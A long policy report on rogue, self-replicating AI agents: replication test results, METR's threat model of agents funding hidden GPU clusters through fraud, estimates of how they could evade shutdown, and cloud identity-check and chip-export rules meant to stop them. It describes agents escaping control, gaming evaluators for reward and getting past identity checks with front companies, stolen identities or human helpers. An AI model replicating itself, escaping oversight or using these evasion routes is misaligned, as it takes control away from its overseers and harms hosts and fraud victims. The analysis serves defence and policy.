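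Developers have given such results less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, then removed it from the list in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a category for further research, so a high score no longer delays a release.

### What the tests leave out

None of these agents had to earn the money for a server before using one. Palisade and Anthropic supplied the machines, and Fudan's systems already had access to theirs. RepliBench tests whether models can obtain money, but it uses simulated companies and people where possible. An Automaton, by contrast, has to save enough money to pay for each copy of itself. An agent that breaks into a server avoids paying for it, but the server's owner then has good reason to remove the agent.

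The tests also mostly leave out that owner. The larger Qwen model takes up 122 GB at one byte per parameter, and a company that monitors its network would have a decent chance of noticing a transfer that size. Some of Palisade's agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead. Hugging Face could refuse such a download, but the request would look much like anyone else's.

Palisade also counted a copy as successful as soon as it responded to a request. Its success rates therefore don't measure whether a copy could last a week, which is what AISI means by persistence. Models did badly at persistence in 2025.

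In December 2025 AISI reported that models still struggled to complete realistic attacks with many stages. By May 2026 a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed one of AISI's simulated network attacks in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. These weren't replication tests, the networks were undefended, and AISI had given the model initial access. But the results make it harder to assume that models will fail because they can't carry out many steps in sequence.

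### From single steps to the whole chain

Suppose an agent has to complete five steps: get money, rent a server, obtain the weights, start a copy and keep it running. It succeeds 90% of the time at four of them and 5% of the time at the fifth. Its average score is 73%, better than the 60% that AISI reported. But its chance of completing all five at the first try is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 ≈ 3.3%

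so one weak step can make the whole chain fail nearly every time, and the average hides it.

An agent that can retry failed steps is far more likely to finish the chain. With ten tries at each step, it is almost certain to complete the four easy ones and has a 40% chance of completing the hard one, so its chance of finishing is also about 40%. Running many copies in parallel has a similar effect. If 100 agents each tried the whole chain once, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 96%. One success may be enough, because the new copy can keep trying.

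These figures are based on the assumption that the attempts are independent. If a model can't pass a check, a thousand copies of it will probably fail for the same reason. But copies can also learn from one another. 华尔街见闻 reports that in Anthropic's experiments, passing debugging notes from one generation to the next raised the success rate for setting up a model from 45% to as much as 84%.

Each failed attempt also gives somebody a chance to notice. Let q be the chance that an attempt at the whole chain succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt gets the agent shut down for good. An agent that keeps trying succeeds before anyone stops it with probability

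q / (q + (1 − q) × d)

If each attempt has a 3.3% chance of success (q), the agent has about a 40% chance of succeeding before defenders shut it down when one failure in 20 leads to a shutdown (d = 5%), and about a 6% chance when half of failures do (d = 50%). In a test without defenders, failures never lead to a shutdown (d = 0), so the agent will eventually succeed if it has enough time and money.

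Defenders would have to act quickly. Palisade's chain took about 54 minutes per server. An agent that succeeds in a third of its attempts would need an average of three attempts per server. That would take under three hours if failures take as long as successes and the agent can find more servers as weak as Palisade's. Hugging Face took about four and a half days to lock out the agents that broke into its systems.

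## METR's estimate of how far rogue agents could grow

Palisade's agent copied its model onto three servers in under three hours, but Palisade had supplied the servers. To make thousands of copies, an agent would have to find its own servers, which would take money or many break-ins. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR tried to work out how large a population of such agents could become and whether anyone could get rid of it.

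### The argument in steps

1. A developer publishes a capable model, a thief steals one, or a model escapes. Some copies end up running with nobody in control.
2. Agents built on those copies earn money, most likely through online crime.
3. They spend the money on processors, which run more agents, which earn more money.
4. They spread the processors over many hidden clusters.
5. The authorities find some of the clusters, but too slowly to get rid of the agents.

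To estimate what rogue agents could earn, METR looked at business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and gets a company to send money to the wrong account. It estimated that agents with 5% of this market would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Agents can't sign contracts as legal persons, but METR thought front companies would probably get them past basic identity checks. Agents could also buy gaming processors, which METR estimated provided about a tenth of the computing power then available for inference. After talking to specialists, METR concluded that competent agents could probably hide most of their clusters. It found no decisive barrier to the whole process.

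That conclusion means only that each of the five steps could succeed, not that success is likely. If each step had an independent 50% chance, all five would succeed only about 3% of the time.

METR nevertheless ranked this threat below others, probably because agents inside AI companies are a more immediate worry. An agent there already has the strongest models, and processors that somebody else pays for, while an agent outside would first have to build a criminal business. METR's later study of rogue deployments focused on those companies. Wiblin, a podcast host who summarised that study, says an agent might take extra computing power there because training rewards models for convincing people, by whatever means they can find, that they have solved a problem.

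### What $100 million a year would rent

Suppose rogue agents have $100 million a year to spend, which is less than METR's estimate, and a data-centre processor costs $2 an hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so one processor costs $17,520 a year, and

$100,000,000 / $17,520 ≈ 5,700 processors

or about 710 servers with eight processors each.

The larger a model is, the fewer copies of it a given amount of computing power can run. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that completed Anthropic's replication test, has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than 1 TB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. Nvidia's H100 processor has 80 GB of memory, so one copy needs at least 13 of them, which in practice means two eight-processor servers. A 10 TB model, which may be closer to the size of a future frontier model, would need about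 20 servers.

| Price per processor-hour | Processors | Copies of GLM-5.2 (16 processors each) | Copies of a 10 TB model (160 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.10 | 10,400 | 650 | 65 |
| $2 | 5,700 | 360 | 36 |
| $4 | 2,850 | 180 | 18 |

The lowest price is what prim.sh charges for a server with one GPU. That GPU is probably smaller than an H100, so the first row probably overstates what the agents could run. The highest price is a guess at what they might pay if reputable hosts turned them away. Model size matters more than price. Moving from GLM-5.2 to the 10 TB model cuts the number of copies by 90%. Compressing a model would allow more copies but might make each one less capable.

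One running copy of a model can serve many agents by answering their requests in turn. If each copy of GLM-5.2 served 50 agents, the copies in the $2 row would support 18,000 agents. That would be a very large criminal organisation, but it would use only a tiny share of the world's AI chips.

Each copy of GLM-5.2 would also cost $32 an hour, or about $280,000 a year, and would have to earn at least that much. Agents' known honest earnings are far below this. The $5,000 to $11,000 a month that Hodge found agents spending over x402 would rent three to eight processors, too few to run one copy.

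### Could agents earn that much?

The 5% share is an assumption, and the agents wouldn't receive all the money victims lose. Banks recover some payments, and money launderers take a cut of the rest. If the agents lost half the money this way, $100 million in fraud would cover the rent for 2,850 processors instead of 5,700.

Competition from human criminals is a bigger problem for the agents. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) explains that criminals also use AI, which lets them work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. Sabin's *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (2026) reports that some of them switched to open-source models when Claude's safeguards hindered them. A criminal using an open-weight model has the same software as a rogue agent built on it, and can also go to a bank in person.

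People will probably also start before rogue agents do, because a person will be able to run a profitable business with an agent's help before an agent can run one alone. That person can keep the profit and rent more servers as the business grows. Rogue agents might then face many competitors and wary victims. A company can avoid many fraudulent transfers by phoning a supplier on a known number before changing the supplier's account details, and more companies will do this as losses grow.

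Unlike a human gang, agents could spend all their profit on processors. They also wouldn't have to stick to email fraud, since an agent capable enough to run one criminal business could presumably try others when the first stopped making money. So $100 million a year is possible for very capable agents, but METR's argument gives little reason to expect it.

### Is it easy to stop agents from renting processors?

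AI safety researchers had argued about the same question before METR's post. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) called for a treaty to stop the spread of models that could copy themselves and adapt in the wild. Segerie thought a point of no return was approaching.

In the discussion that followed, one participant replied that it would be hard to stop agents from committing crimes but relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing power. He also thought a large population would be easier to detect because it would be doing more. The others weren't convinced. Closing off paid access would mean controlling who rents or buys ordinary eight-processor servers, which many legitimate businesses use. Most gaming processors and many data-centre processors are untracked. Agents could hire intermediaries or use front companies. One participant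 reported renting three servers with eight H100s each the week before, with no identity check.

That is good evidence that a small cluster was easy to rent, but the cluster had only 24 processors. Agents would need about 240 such rentals to reach 710 servers, and each would give a host or payment company another chance to notice something odd. But if they spread the rentals over many sellers, each seller might see only a few.

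The two sides agreed on more than they seemed to. The participant who made the longest case against an easy shutdown didn't expect rogue agents to get even 5% of the world's processors, or to compete with a well-funded company. He thought governments could keep them away from most of the supply, and that this would get easier as newer, more carefully handled chips made up more of it. But he argued that some agents would survive even a determined effort to remove them. Both sides could be right, because control over rentals might hold the agents to a few hundred processors without ever reducing that number to zero.

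### Would hidden clusters stay hidden?

The argument that rogue agents could survive is based on a comparison with insurgent groups and hacker networks, which have often outlasted expensive efforts to destroy them. Agents could divide themselves into dozens or hundreds of cells, each with its own security, so finding one would reveal little about the others.

Suppose the 710 servers are in 36 clusters of about 20, and investigators have a 10% chance of finding any given cluster each month. A cluster then has a 28% chance of lasting a year. The agents lose three or four clusters a month, but if they rent the servers, they forfeit only the time they have already paid for. They can then rent a replacement with the roughly $234,000 a month they were spending on each lost cluster. Investigators would do far more damage by cutting off the agents' income, or by finding a supplier that several clusters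 share.

This assumes that finding one cluster doesn't make investigators more likely to find the others, which may not be true. All the clusters might run the same model and make the same mistakes, so that investigators could identify them all from one pattern of network traffic. A seized server might also contain payment records or addresses that lead to other clusters. The agents could reduce this risk by having the clusters share nothing, but then each cluster would have to earn enough to cover its own costs, and one that lost its income couldn't borrow from the rest.

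Agents that bought processors and set them up in ordinary buildings would have no hosting company to shut them down, but they would have to hide their electricity use. A server with eight H100s can draw around 10 kilowatts. One copy of GLM-5.2 needs two servers, or about 20 kilowatts, which a small commercial building might supply without attracting attention. A cluster of 20 servers would need 200 kilowatts before cooling, and a landlord or power company would have a good chance of noticing. However, a large model could be spread across more than one site. One participant calculated that 20 such servers could probably share a 10 TB model over an ordinary data-centre connection, though he thought the speed was borderline.

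Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, thinks nobody could unplug a rogue agent running on outside hardware. Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* quotes his reasoning that the agent would either be paying for its service or be hiding from whoever was paying. A host may have no reason to disconnect a paying customer, but it still can, as Conway could disconnect any Automaton. A hidden agent is safer, but only until someone notices it.

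### Keeping up with newer models

Even agents that stayed hidden could fall behind the large AI companies. They would have far fewer processors, so they couldn't train models as good as the companies' newest ones, which defenders could use to look for them. Participants in the 2024 discussion thought rogue agents would have to be extremely good at replicating or at improving themselves to keep pace.

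But the agents wouldn't need to train their own models if they could download each new open-weight model. They would then be about as far behind the frontier as the best open-weight model they could afford to run.

A general slowdown in AI development would give rogue agents a better chance of keeping up. One participant wasn't worried by this, because a world that could agree on a slowdown could presumably agree to restrict rogue agents as well. Another thought that getting rid of the agents might be much harder than agreeing on a slowdown. He guessed that powerful agents at large would make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work, but gave no calculation.

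### Amodei's warning about a botnet

Two years later, in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for such a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that efforts to prevent harm can keep up. One reason he gave was the threat of a swarm of rogue agents like those that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable.

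Amodei worried that such a swarm might be able to seize the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, and hold it through a botnet. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* quotes his sentence in full. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) reports that his proposed remedies were giving outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, letting American AI companies coordinate despite antitrust law, and seeking cooperation from authoritarian governments.

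Banks and sellers have much less opportunity to interfere with a botnet than with METR's agents, because a botnet hijacks other people's devices while the agents pay for most of their processors. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, told Sabin that an AI botnet would still need models and computing power. A company that sells access to a closed model can cut the attackers off, and attackers who use an open-weight model have to pay for the processors. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

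Rogue agents may have more room to grow than he suggests. In METR's argument, they pay for processors with money from fraud, and the agent that Symantec found was designed to run on other people's AI services. Hijacked devices also don't all need to run a model. According to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, a botnet researcher at Georgia Tech, expects a real AI botnet to install on each device a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere. A few hundred copies of a model could then direct a very large number of devices, but those copies would still need proper servers, which investigators could look for.

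John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Gulf News that a takeover was "completely unrealistic" for now because today's smart models need massive data centres just to run. That isn't true of GLM-5.2, which needs about two servers. Companies need huge data centres to train models and serve millions of customers, but a rogue agent could operate without doing either. Thickstun also said he would worry more if there were theoretical evidence that models could copy themselves onto other systems. Palisade had published evidence of this four months earlier, though it came from tests on computers with deliberately planted flaws, according to Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self replicate onto new machines* (2026).

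A better objection is that Amodei doesn't explain what taking over the internet would involve. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that the internet consists of so many different networks and technologies that a single takeover is nearly impossible. Greg Notch of the security company Expel complained that anyone can invent such plots if they don't have to show how the plots could happen.

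Serious disruption takes much less than a takeover of the whole internet. In 2016 criminals used Mirai, a botnet of hijacked routers and cameras, to attack Sony's PlayStation Network and Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites. The attack on Dyn made Amazon, PayPal and other large sites unreachable for many users. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel thinks agents could cause billions of dollars in damage today by compromising a few widely used software providers. That danger is more believable than a takeover, and it doesn't require the botnet to last very long.

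People have already begun to suspect rogue agents of causing ordinary failures. After outages in November 2026 at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and several other organisations, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, repeated a contact's theory that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

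A month after Amodei's essay, his company published the study of cheap household devices, partly in answer to critics who said that models were too large to move around and had nowhere to run. Zhou and Freeman found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get inference running on eight of nine types of hardware. They estimate that a population of small models spreading through such devices could double within days and would have no central point to shut off.

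Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Global News that running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make", and saw some "vendor exaggeration" (*Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University was more cautious, saying that nobody yet knows how likely such a spread is (Geo News, *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down*, 2026). Martin's view is better supported for now, because the small models still couldn't replicate unaided. According to Tom's Hardware, they could ask a larger model for help but made no meaningful use of it.

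Such devices would probably be a poor substitute for rented processors. If the population doubled every three days, it would grow from one device to 2 million in about nine weeks. Zhou and Freeman estimate that 2 million devices would provide about as much inference as 40 H100s, which cost $80 an hour in total at METR-style prices of $2 each. Matching the 5,700 processors that $100 million rents would take 285 million devices.

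Internet providers already have a way to slow this kind of growth. During the Mirai attacks, some providers told customers that their devices were infected and limited those customers to a short list of safe websites until they fixed the problem. A population that doubles every three days grows by about 26% a day, so providers would have to isolate or clean up about a fifth of the infected devices every day to keep the number from rising.

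## Identity checks on customers who rent computing power

Rogue agents with money would still have to find someone willing to rent them processors, but some hosts don't ask who their customers are. In January 2024 the US government proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. The government doesn't seem to have finalized the rule, which would have missed most small agents.

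### The Commerce Department's proposal

The proposal for identity checks began as a measure against foreign hackers. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, describes how hackers rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to new ones. Some rent through foreign resellers, who may not record their customers' identities. An executive order in January 2021 directed the Commerce Department to write rules on identifying foreign customers. A second order, in October 2023, added a requirement to report foreigners who train large AI models.

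The rule would cover every American company that rents out processors, storage or networks on which customers can run software of their choice. That includes free trials, cheap virtual servers and American resellers of other companies' machines. It would not cover the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies. It probably also wouldn't cover companies that sell only inference, because their customers send requests to a model and can't install anything. If so, an agent that rented an American server and bought inference from one of those companies would face a check only when renting the server.

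A provider would have to ask every new customer for a name, postal address, email address, phone number and source of payment, and record the internet addresses used to manage the account. Commerce found that providers normally asked for only an email address and a payment method. Conway Cloud, where an Automaton can sign in with only its wallet, would have to start asking for names if it counts as an American company.

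The provider would then verify the identity of foreign customers only. It could choose its own method, with or without documents, as long as it arrived at a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. Commerce decided against requiring national identification numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have to identify the company's "beneficial owners", meaning anyone who owned at least 25% of the company or had substantial control over it.

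These rules are much better suited to foreign hackers than to rogue agents. An agent has no nationality, and many of the developers it might escape from are American. If it opened an account in an American's name, the provider would have to record the details but wouldn't have to verify them. The Commerce Department asked the public whether those details would be enough to tell foreign customers from American ones. The question about company owners has a similar gap, because the rule counts only individuals as beneficial owners. A company whose decisions all came from an agent could truthfully name its human shareholders without mentioning the agent.

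The deadlines are also slow compared with software that can copy itself to a new server in an hour:

| What happens | What the proposal would require |
|---|---|
| A foreigner trains a large model on rented machines | The provider reports it within 15 days |
| The same, through a foreign reseller | The reseller tells the provider within 15 days, and the provider reports it within 30 days of the transaction |
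| Evidence emerges that a foreign reseller isn't checking its customers | The provider ends the relationship within 30 days |
| Commerce restricts a foreign person, or customers in a foreign country | Providers have at least 180 days to comply |
| A customer closes an account | The provider keeps the identity records for two years |

A provider that notices an attack coming from one of its servers could still disconnect that server without waiting for Commerce. The two years of records would mainly help investigators after the agent has gone.

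The public had until 29 April 2024 to comment. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 order, the basis for the training reports and for most of the duties on foreign resellers. The 2021 order remains in effect, and a March 2026 presidential notice still lists it among the measures against foreign hacking (Federal Register, 2026), so Commerce could presumably finish the identity-check rule without a new law.

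There is little sign that the Commerce Department will finalize its proposed rule on identity checks for cloud customers. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in a database of technology rules, still listed the comments as being processed in April 2026, two years after the comment period closed. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* also lists the rule as not enacted. No final rule seems to have followed by the end of 2026, and Commerce expected to give companies up to a year to comply after issuing one.

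### Why a training threshold misses an agent

Before Commerce published its proposal, researchers had suggested borrowing identity checks from banking. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Egan and Heim, proposed that cloud companies identify customers who rented very large amounts of advanced computing power, report high-risk ones to the government and refuse service to any the government was worried about. Egan and Heim set the threshold high because they thought monitoring every model would burden the industry and give officials more information than they could use. They accepted that some models built or used by malicious people would escape notice.

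*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and other co-authors, proposes a larger role for cloud companies. They would keep records, verify what customers tell them about their work and, where necessary, enforce the rules by cutting off service. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes extending such checks worldwide. Providers would log each customer's usage under a verified identity and refuse large amounts of computing power to anyone unverified, and regulators would inspect the logs. The main aim is to let governments pause the training of frontier models.

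A high threshold makes sense for that purpose, because training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing. The 2023 order used 10^26 operations as its threshold for reporting on large models, and Commerce planned to set its own technical conditions later. An agent's computing is tiny in comparison. A server with eight H100s can do about 8 × 10^15 operations a second. If it runs at 40% of that speed for a month, or about 2.6 million seconds, it does

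8 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 8 × 10^21 operations

The threshold is about 12,000 times the computation the server could do in a month, so the server would take about 1,000 years to reach it. With $100 million a year, a customer could rent 5,700 processors, which would still need about 17 months, and only if they spent all that time training a single model.

The Commerce reports would cover only training, but a working agent uses its processors for inference, so it could run for years on a thousand servers without triggering a report. Lowering the threshold wouldn't change this. At 10^22 operations, providers would have to report foreign customers who spent a couple of months adapting a small model on one server, but not an agent running an already trained model it had downloaded.

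### The Remote Access Security Act and the November 2026 rule

US policymakers have since focused more on Chinese companies that rent chips they aren't allowed to buy. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate access to controlled chips over a network as it already regulates their export, with powers to issue licences and impose penalties. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. It reached the Senate the next day and had gone no further by June, according to Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*, an unofficial tracker. In November, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) still described it as proposed. If the Senate doesn't pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027,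 its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The Commerce Department introduced its own rule without waiting for the Senate. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a lot of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed that also accounts for the precision of the arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

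This rule comes closer to catching agents, because it counts the computing power a customer can use, whether for training or inference. But one copy of GLM-5.2 on 16 H100s would use only about 2% of the allowance, and a hidden cluster of 160 H100s about 21%. The rule also applies only to Chinese companies, so it wouldn't cover a rogue agent unless the agent rented through one.

The rule's treatment of intermediaries is its most useful part for controlling agents. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and data centres may have to learn about their "customers' customers". Katten adds that if a data centre won't answer questions about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know that something prohibited is going on. Neither Hetzner nor Compute Lease currently gains much by asking who is using its machines, but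 a similar presumption in an identity rule would give Hetzner a reason to ask Compute Lease.

The rule may not survive a legal challenge. According to WilmerHale, Commerce used to advise that renting out computing power wasn't an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Commerce had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access. A data-centre operator that sued could cite both positions. Commerce could answer that the licence applies to shipments of chips, which it clearly may regulate. But that defence is weaker where the rule restricts what a foreign company does with chips it already has.

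China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies to obtain users' real identities for services such as internet access and domain registration, and the big Chinese cloud companies ask customers to register under their real names. The EU's AI Act puts its duties mainly on the companies that develop large models and uses a training threshold of 10^25 operations to help identify those models. That is a tenth of the American figure, but one server would still need about 100 years to reach it. European and British network-security rules require cloud companies to manage risks and report serious incidents, but they don't impose a general duty to identify customers.

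### What could catch a small agent

An agent can get computing power by renting it alone, by having a person rent it, or by using somebody else's account. Each of the checks a host might use works better in some of these cases than in others:

| Check | Agent renting alone | A person renting for the agent | Somebody else's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity at sign-up | The agent needs a false or borrowed identity | The person passes honestly | The owner has already passed |
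| Payment details | May lead to the agent's other servers | Lead to the person | Lead to the victim |
| Monitoring behaviour | Works if the agent does something unusual | The same | Works better, because the host knows the owner's normal use |
| Named responsible person | The agent has nobody to name | Gives the host someone to call | The owner wants the agent stopped |

Identity checks at sign-up are the only checks discussed here that can prevent a customer's first rental. AI models failed AISI's identity check in 2025, but newer models may do better. A check at sign-up also cannot establish who controls the account six months later.

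Once investigators find one of an agent's servers, payment details can help them find the others. Suppose an agent rents from three hosts and pays them all from one USDC wallet. The first host's records identify the wallet, and the public ledger shows which other addresses it paid. Investigators can then contact the other two hosts and ask Circle to freeze the wallet. Commerce's proposal would have created some of these records by requiring providers to record each customer's means of payment. The method works less well if the agent uses a separate wallet for each host, though investigators may still be able to trace the wallets to a common source of money.

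Monitoring behaviour has the best record so far. Alibaba Cloud's firewall caught ROME mining cryptocurrency, and Hugging Face's monitoring software caught OpenAI's agents. An identity check would not have helped in either case, because well-known companies were running the agents on their own machines. The US Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, told the Department of Commerce that good security practices would deter abuse better than identity checks. Its members would have to pay for the checks, so it isn't neutral, but these two incidents support its claim.

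Commerce had already partly accepted the argument. It offered to exempt providers from the identity rules if they set up a programme to detect "red flags", patterns that suggest an attack. It would also consider whether they shared information with other providers and helped the police. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June 2026, takes a similar approach. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that the bill would let cloud companies voluntarily tell Commerce when they suspect misuse of their services.

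Monitoring mostly finds agents that do something conspicuous. An agent that writes blog posts for money produces much the same traffic as a small publisher. The host could inspect the server to see what was running, but customers would object, and a trusted execution environment would prevent it.

Requiring customers to name a person responsible for each agent would help with these quieter agents. Financial firms are considering similar rules for agents that make payments. A host could ask customers whether they were running an agent and who would answer for it. If the agent began behaving oddly, the host could phone that person and suspend the server if nobody replied within, say, an hour. This would work well for an overspending or careless agent whose owner wanted to help. Someone who released an agent on purpose could give a false name or not mention the agent, but the host could still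 act on an unanswered call without first proving that the agent was rogue, which could take days.

### Privacy and the cost to small hosts

Any of these checks would mostly affect people who have nothing to do with rogue agents. Under Commerce's proposal, even an American renting a server for a family website would have to give the host personal details, and the host would keep the required records for two years after the account closed. Small hosts may not protect these records well. Some customers also have good reasons for anonymity, such as people who publish criticism of a violent government.

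Commerce answered that providers would have to store the records securely and limit access to staff who needed them. It also asked whether providers should delete the records of accounts that only Americans used. Deleting them might reduce the harm from a leak, but investigators would want those records if an agent had used an American's name.

A narrower rule could check only customers who rent GPUs. This would spare family websites and most political blogs, which don't need GPUs, but still cover agents that need them to run their own models. It would miss agents that rent a basic server and buy inference from someone else, so the rule would have to cover inference sellers too. Those sellers could reasonably exempt customers who spend only a few dollars a day.

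Cost is a harder problem for small companies. Commerce estimated that checking one new customer would take a manager about 20 minutes and cost $39. That is as much as prim.sh charges for 35 hours on its GPU server, or for more than five months on its basic one. At that price, a customer who wants a machine for an hour would not be worth checking. Automated checks would probably cost much less, but a capable agent might fool them more easily.

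The Commerce Department estimated that the rule would cost between about $270,000 and $172 million a year in total. The range is wide mainly because the department didn't know whether the rule would affect 25 companies or 1,837. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted a proper assessment of the cost to small businesses. The i2Coalition, a trade group of mostly small and medium-sized hosting and cloud companies, wrote *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024).

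The US Commerce Department considered exempting small companies from the identity checks but decided against it, because attackers could then rent from those companies to avoid the checks. AI agents could do the same, and they might choose small hosts over large ones because small hosts are more likely to accept cryptocurrency and less likely to have a security team. Commerce would let American resellers adopt the identity programme of the company whose machines they resell, so they would not have to design their own, but they would still have to check each customer.

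### Foreign hosts, false identities and willing humans

Some companies that commented on an earlier draft warned that stricter rules would drive foreign customers to cloud companies outside the United States. Hetzner, for example, is a German company, so the American proposal wouldn't apply to the servers it rents out in Germany. An agent can switch providers more easily than a business, because it has no staff or long contracts and may need to transfer only its files.

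Decentralised GPU markets would be hard to regulate even inside the United States. The proposal sets no minimum size for providers, so an American who rented out a single gaming GPU on such a market might need a written programme for checking customers' identities and an annual certificate. Few would comply, and the Commerce Department would struggle to find those who didn't.

Checks at the larger companies would still make computing power more expensive for rogue agents. The US Commerce Department believes four companies dominate the American market. If they and other reputable hosts turned rogue agents away, the remaining sellers could charge more. If the price doubled, the agents could afford half as many processors, but an agent that needs only one server could easily afford the higher price.

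Using a stolen identity is a more direct way around the checks. Some commenters on the earlier draft expected the rule to fail because skilled hackers know how to avoid identity checks. Their argument is strongest for hijacked accounts, whose owners may have passed every check honestly. Stronger passwords, spending caps and alerts about unusual use protect those accounts more than a stricter check at sign-up would.

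Opening a new account with an invented or stolen identity is riskier for the agent. The person whose identity was stolen may complain, or two hosts may notice that customers with different addresses used the same documents. One false identity may be enough to rent one server, but an agent running on hundreds of servers would need many separate rentals. If every host checked identities and compared customer records, the agent would need many false identities or would have to reuse a few suspiciously often. Comparing records would also mean sharing innocent customers' data, so Commerce suggested software that lets companies look for suspicious patterns without revealing who their customers are.

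A person who willingly rents servers for an agent can pass every identity check without lying about who they are. A criminal might do this for a share of the profit, and someone else might do it because they believe the agent deserves to be free. The agent could also hire someone who thinks they are working for an ordinary company. No check at sign-up is likely to solve this problem, because the host can't know what the customer will do with the machine.

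Even so, the host would have that person's name. Police could question them, seize their equipment and perhaps find out where else the agent was running. Someone who had been deceived would probably cooperate. If the helper was a paid criminal in a country that wouldn't assist, investigators could still ask every host that kept records to search for accounts in that name.

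## Physical concentration of AI chips

An agent that gets past every identity check still has to run on a chip that someone made, sold and installed. Only a few companies make the best AI chips, and a small number of owners hold most of them. Governments therefore have strong control over anyone who needs thousands of chips, much less over an agent that needs eight, and almost none over an agent that runs on a gaming card.

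### Why chips are easier to control than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known argument for controlling AI through its hardware. AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power. Once data and algorithms are published, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and they can't be taken back. Computing power comes from physical objects, and according to the paper, four properties make those objects easier to govern.

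Large groups of chips are detectable because a big AI data centre holds tens of thousands of them, can cover as much ground as several football fields and needs its own cooling and power supply. Chips are also excludable because whoever has a chip can disconnect everyone else from it. A hacker may gain access, but the owner can disconnect the hacker after noticing. Chips are quantifiable because an official can count them and look up how fast each one is.

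Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. In 2024 Nvidia designed more than 90% of data-centre GPUs, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says TSMC still makes almost every leading AI chip. ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a rogue agent, or a government that wanted to shelter one, couldn't quickly set up a rival supply.

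Sastry and colleagues were thinking mainly of companies that train large models. They acknowledge that hardware controls work less well on small deployments, particularly when anyone can download the model. They thought a single copy of a trained model might need only a few dozen chips, which makes it extremely hard to identify the computers running it. A rogue agent running on an open-weight model is this kind of small deployment.

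### Who owns the chips, and where they are

*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It counts the leading AI chips, converting each type into "H100-equivalents" by comparing its top speed with that of Nvidia's H100. By this measure, Google alone had about a quarter of the total, equal to around 5 million H100s.

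Estimates of China's share vary more. Epoch puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and anything they rent abroad. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gets about 11% from the same database by measuring the electricity the chips draw instead of the calculations they can do. Chinese chips do fewer calculations per watt, which probably explains most of the difference. A chart in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, gives China 15% and the United States 75%, with no explanation of what is counted. In all three, American companies or sites have most of the total.

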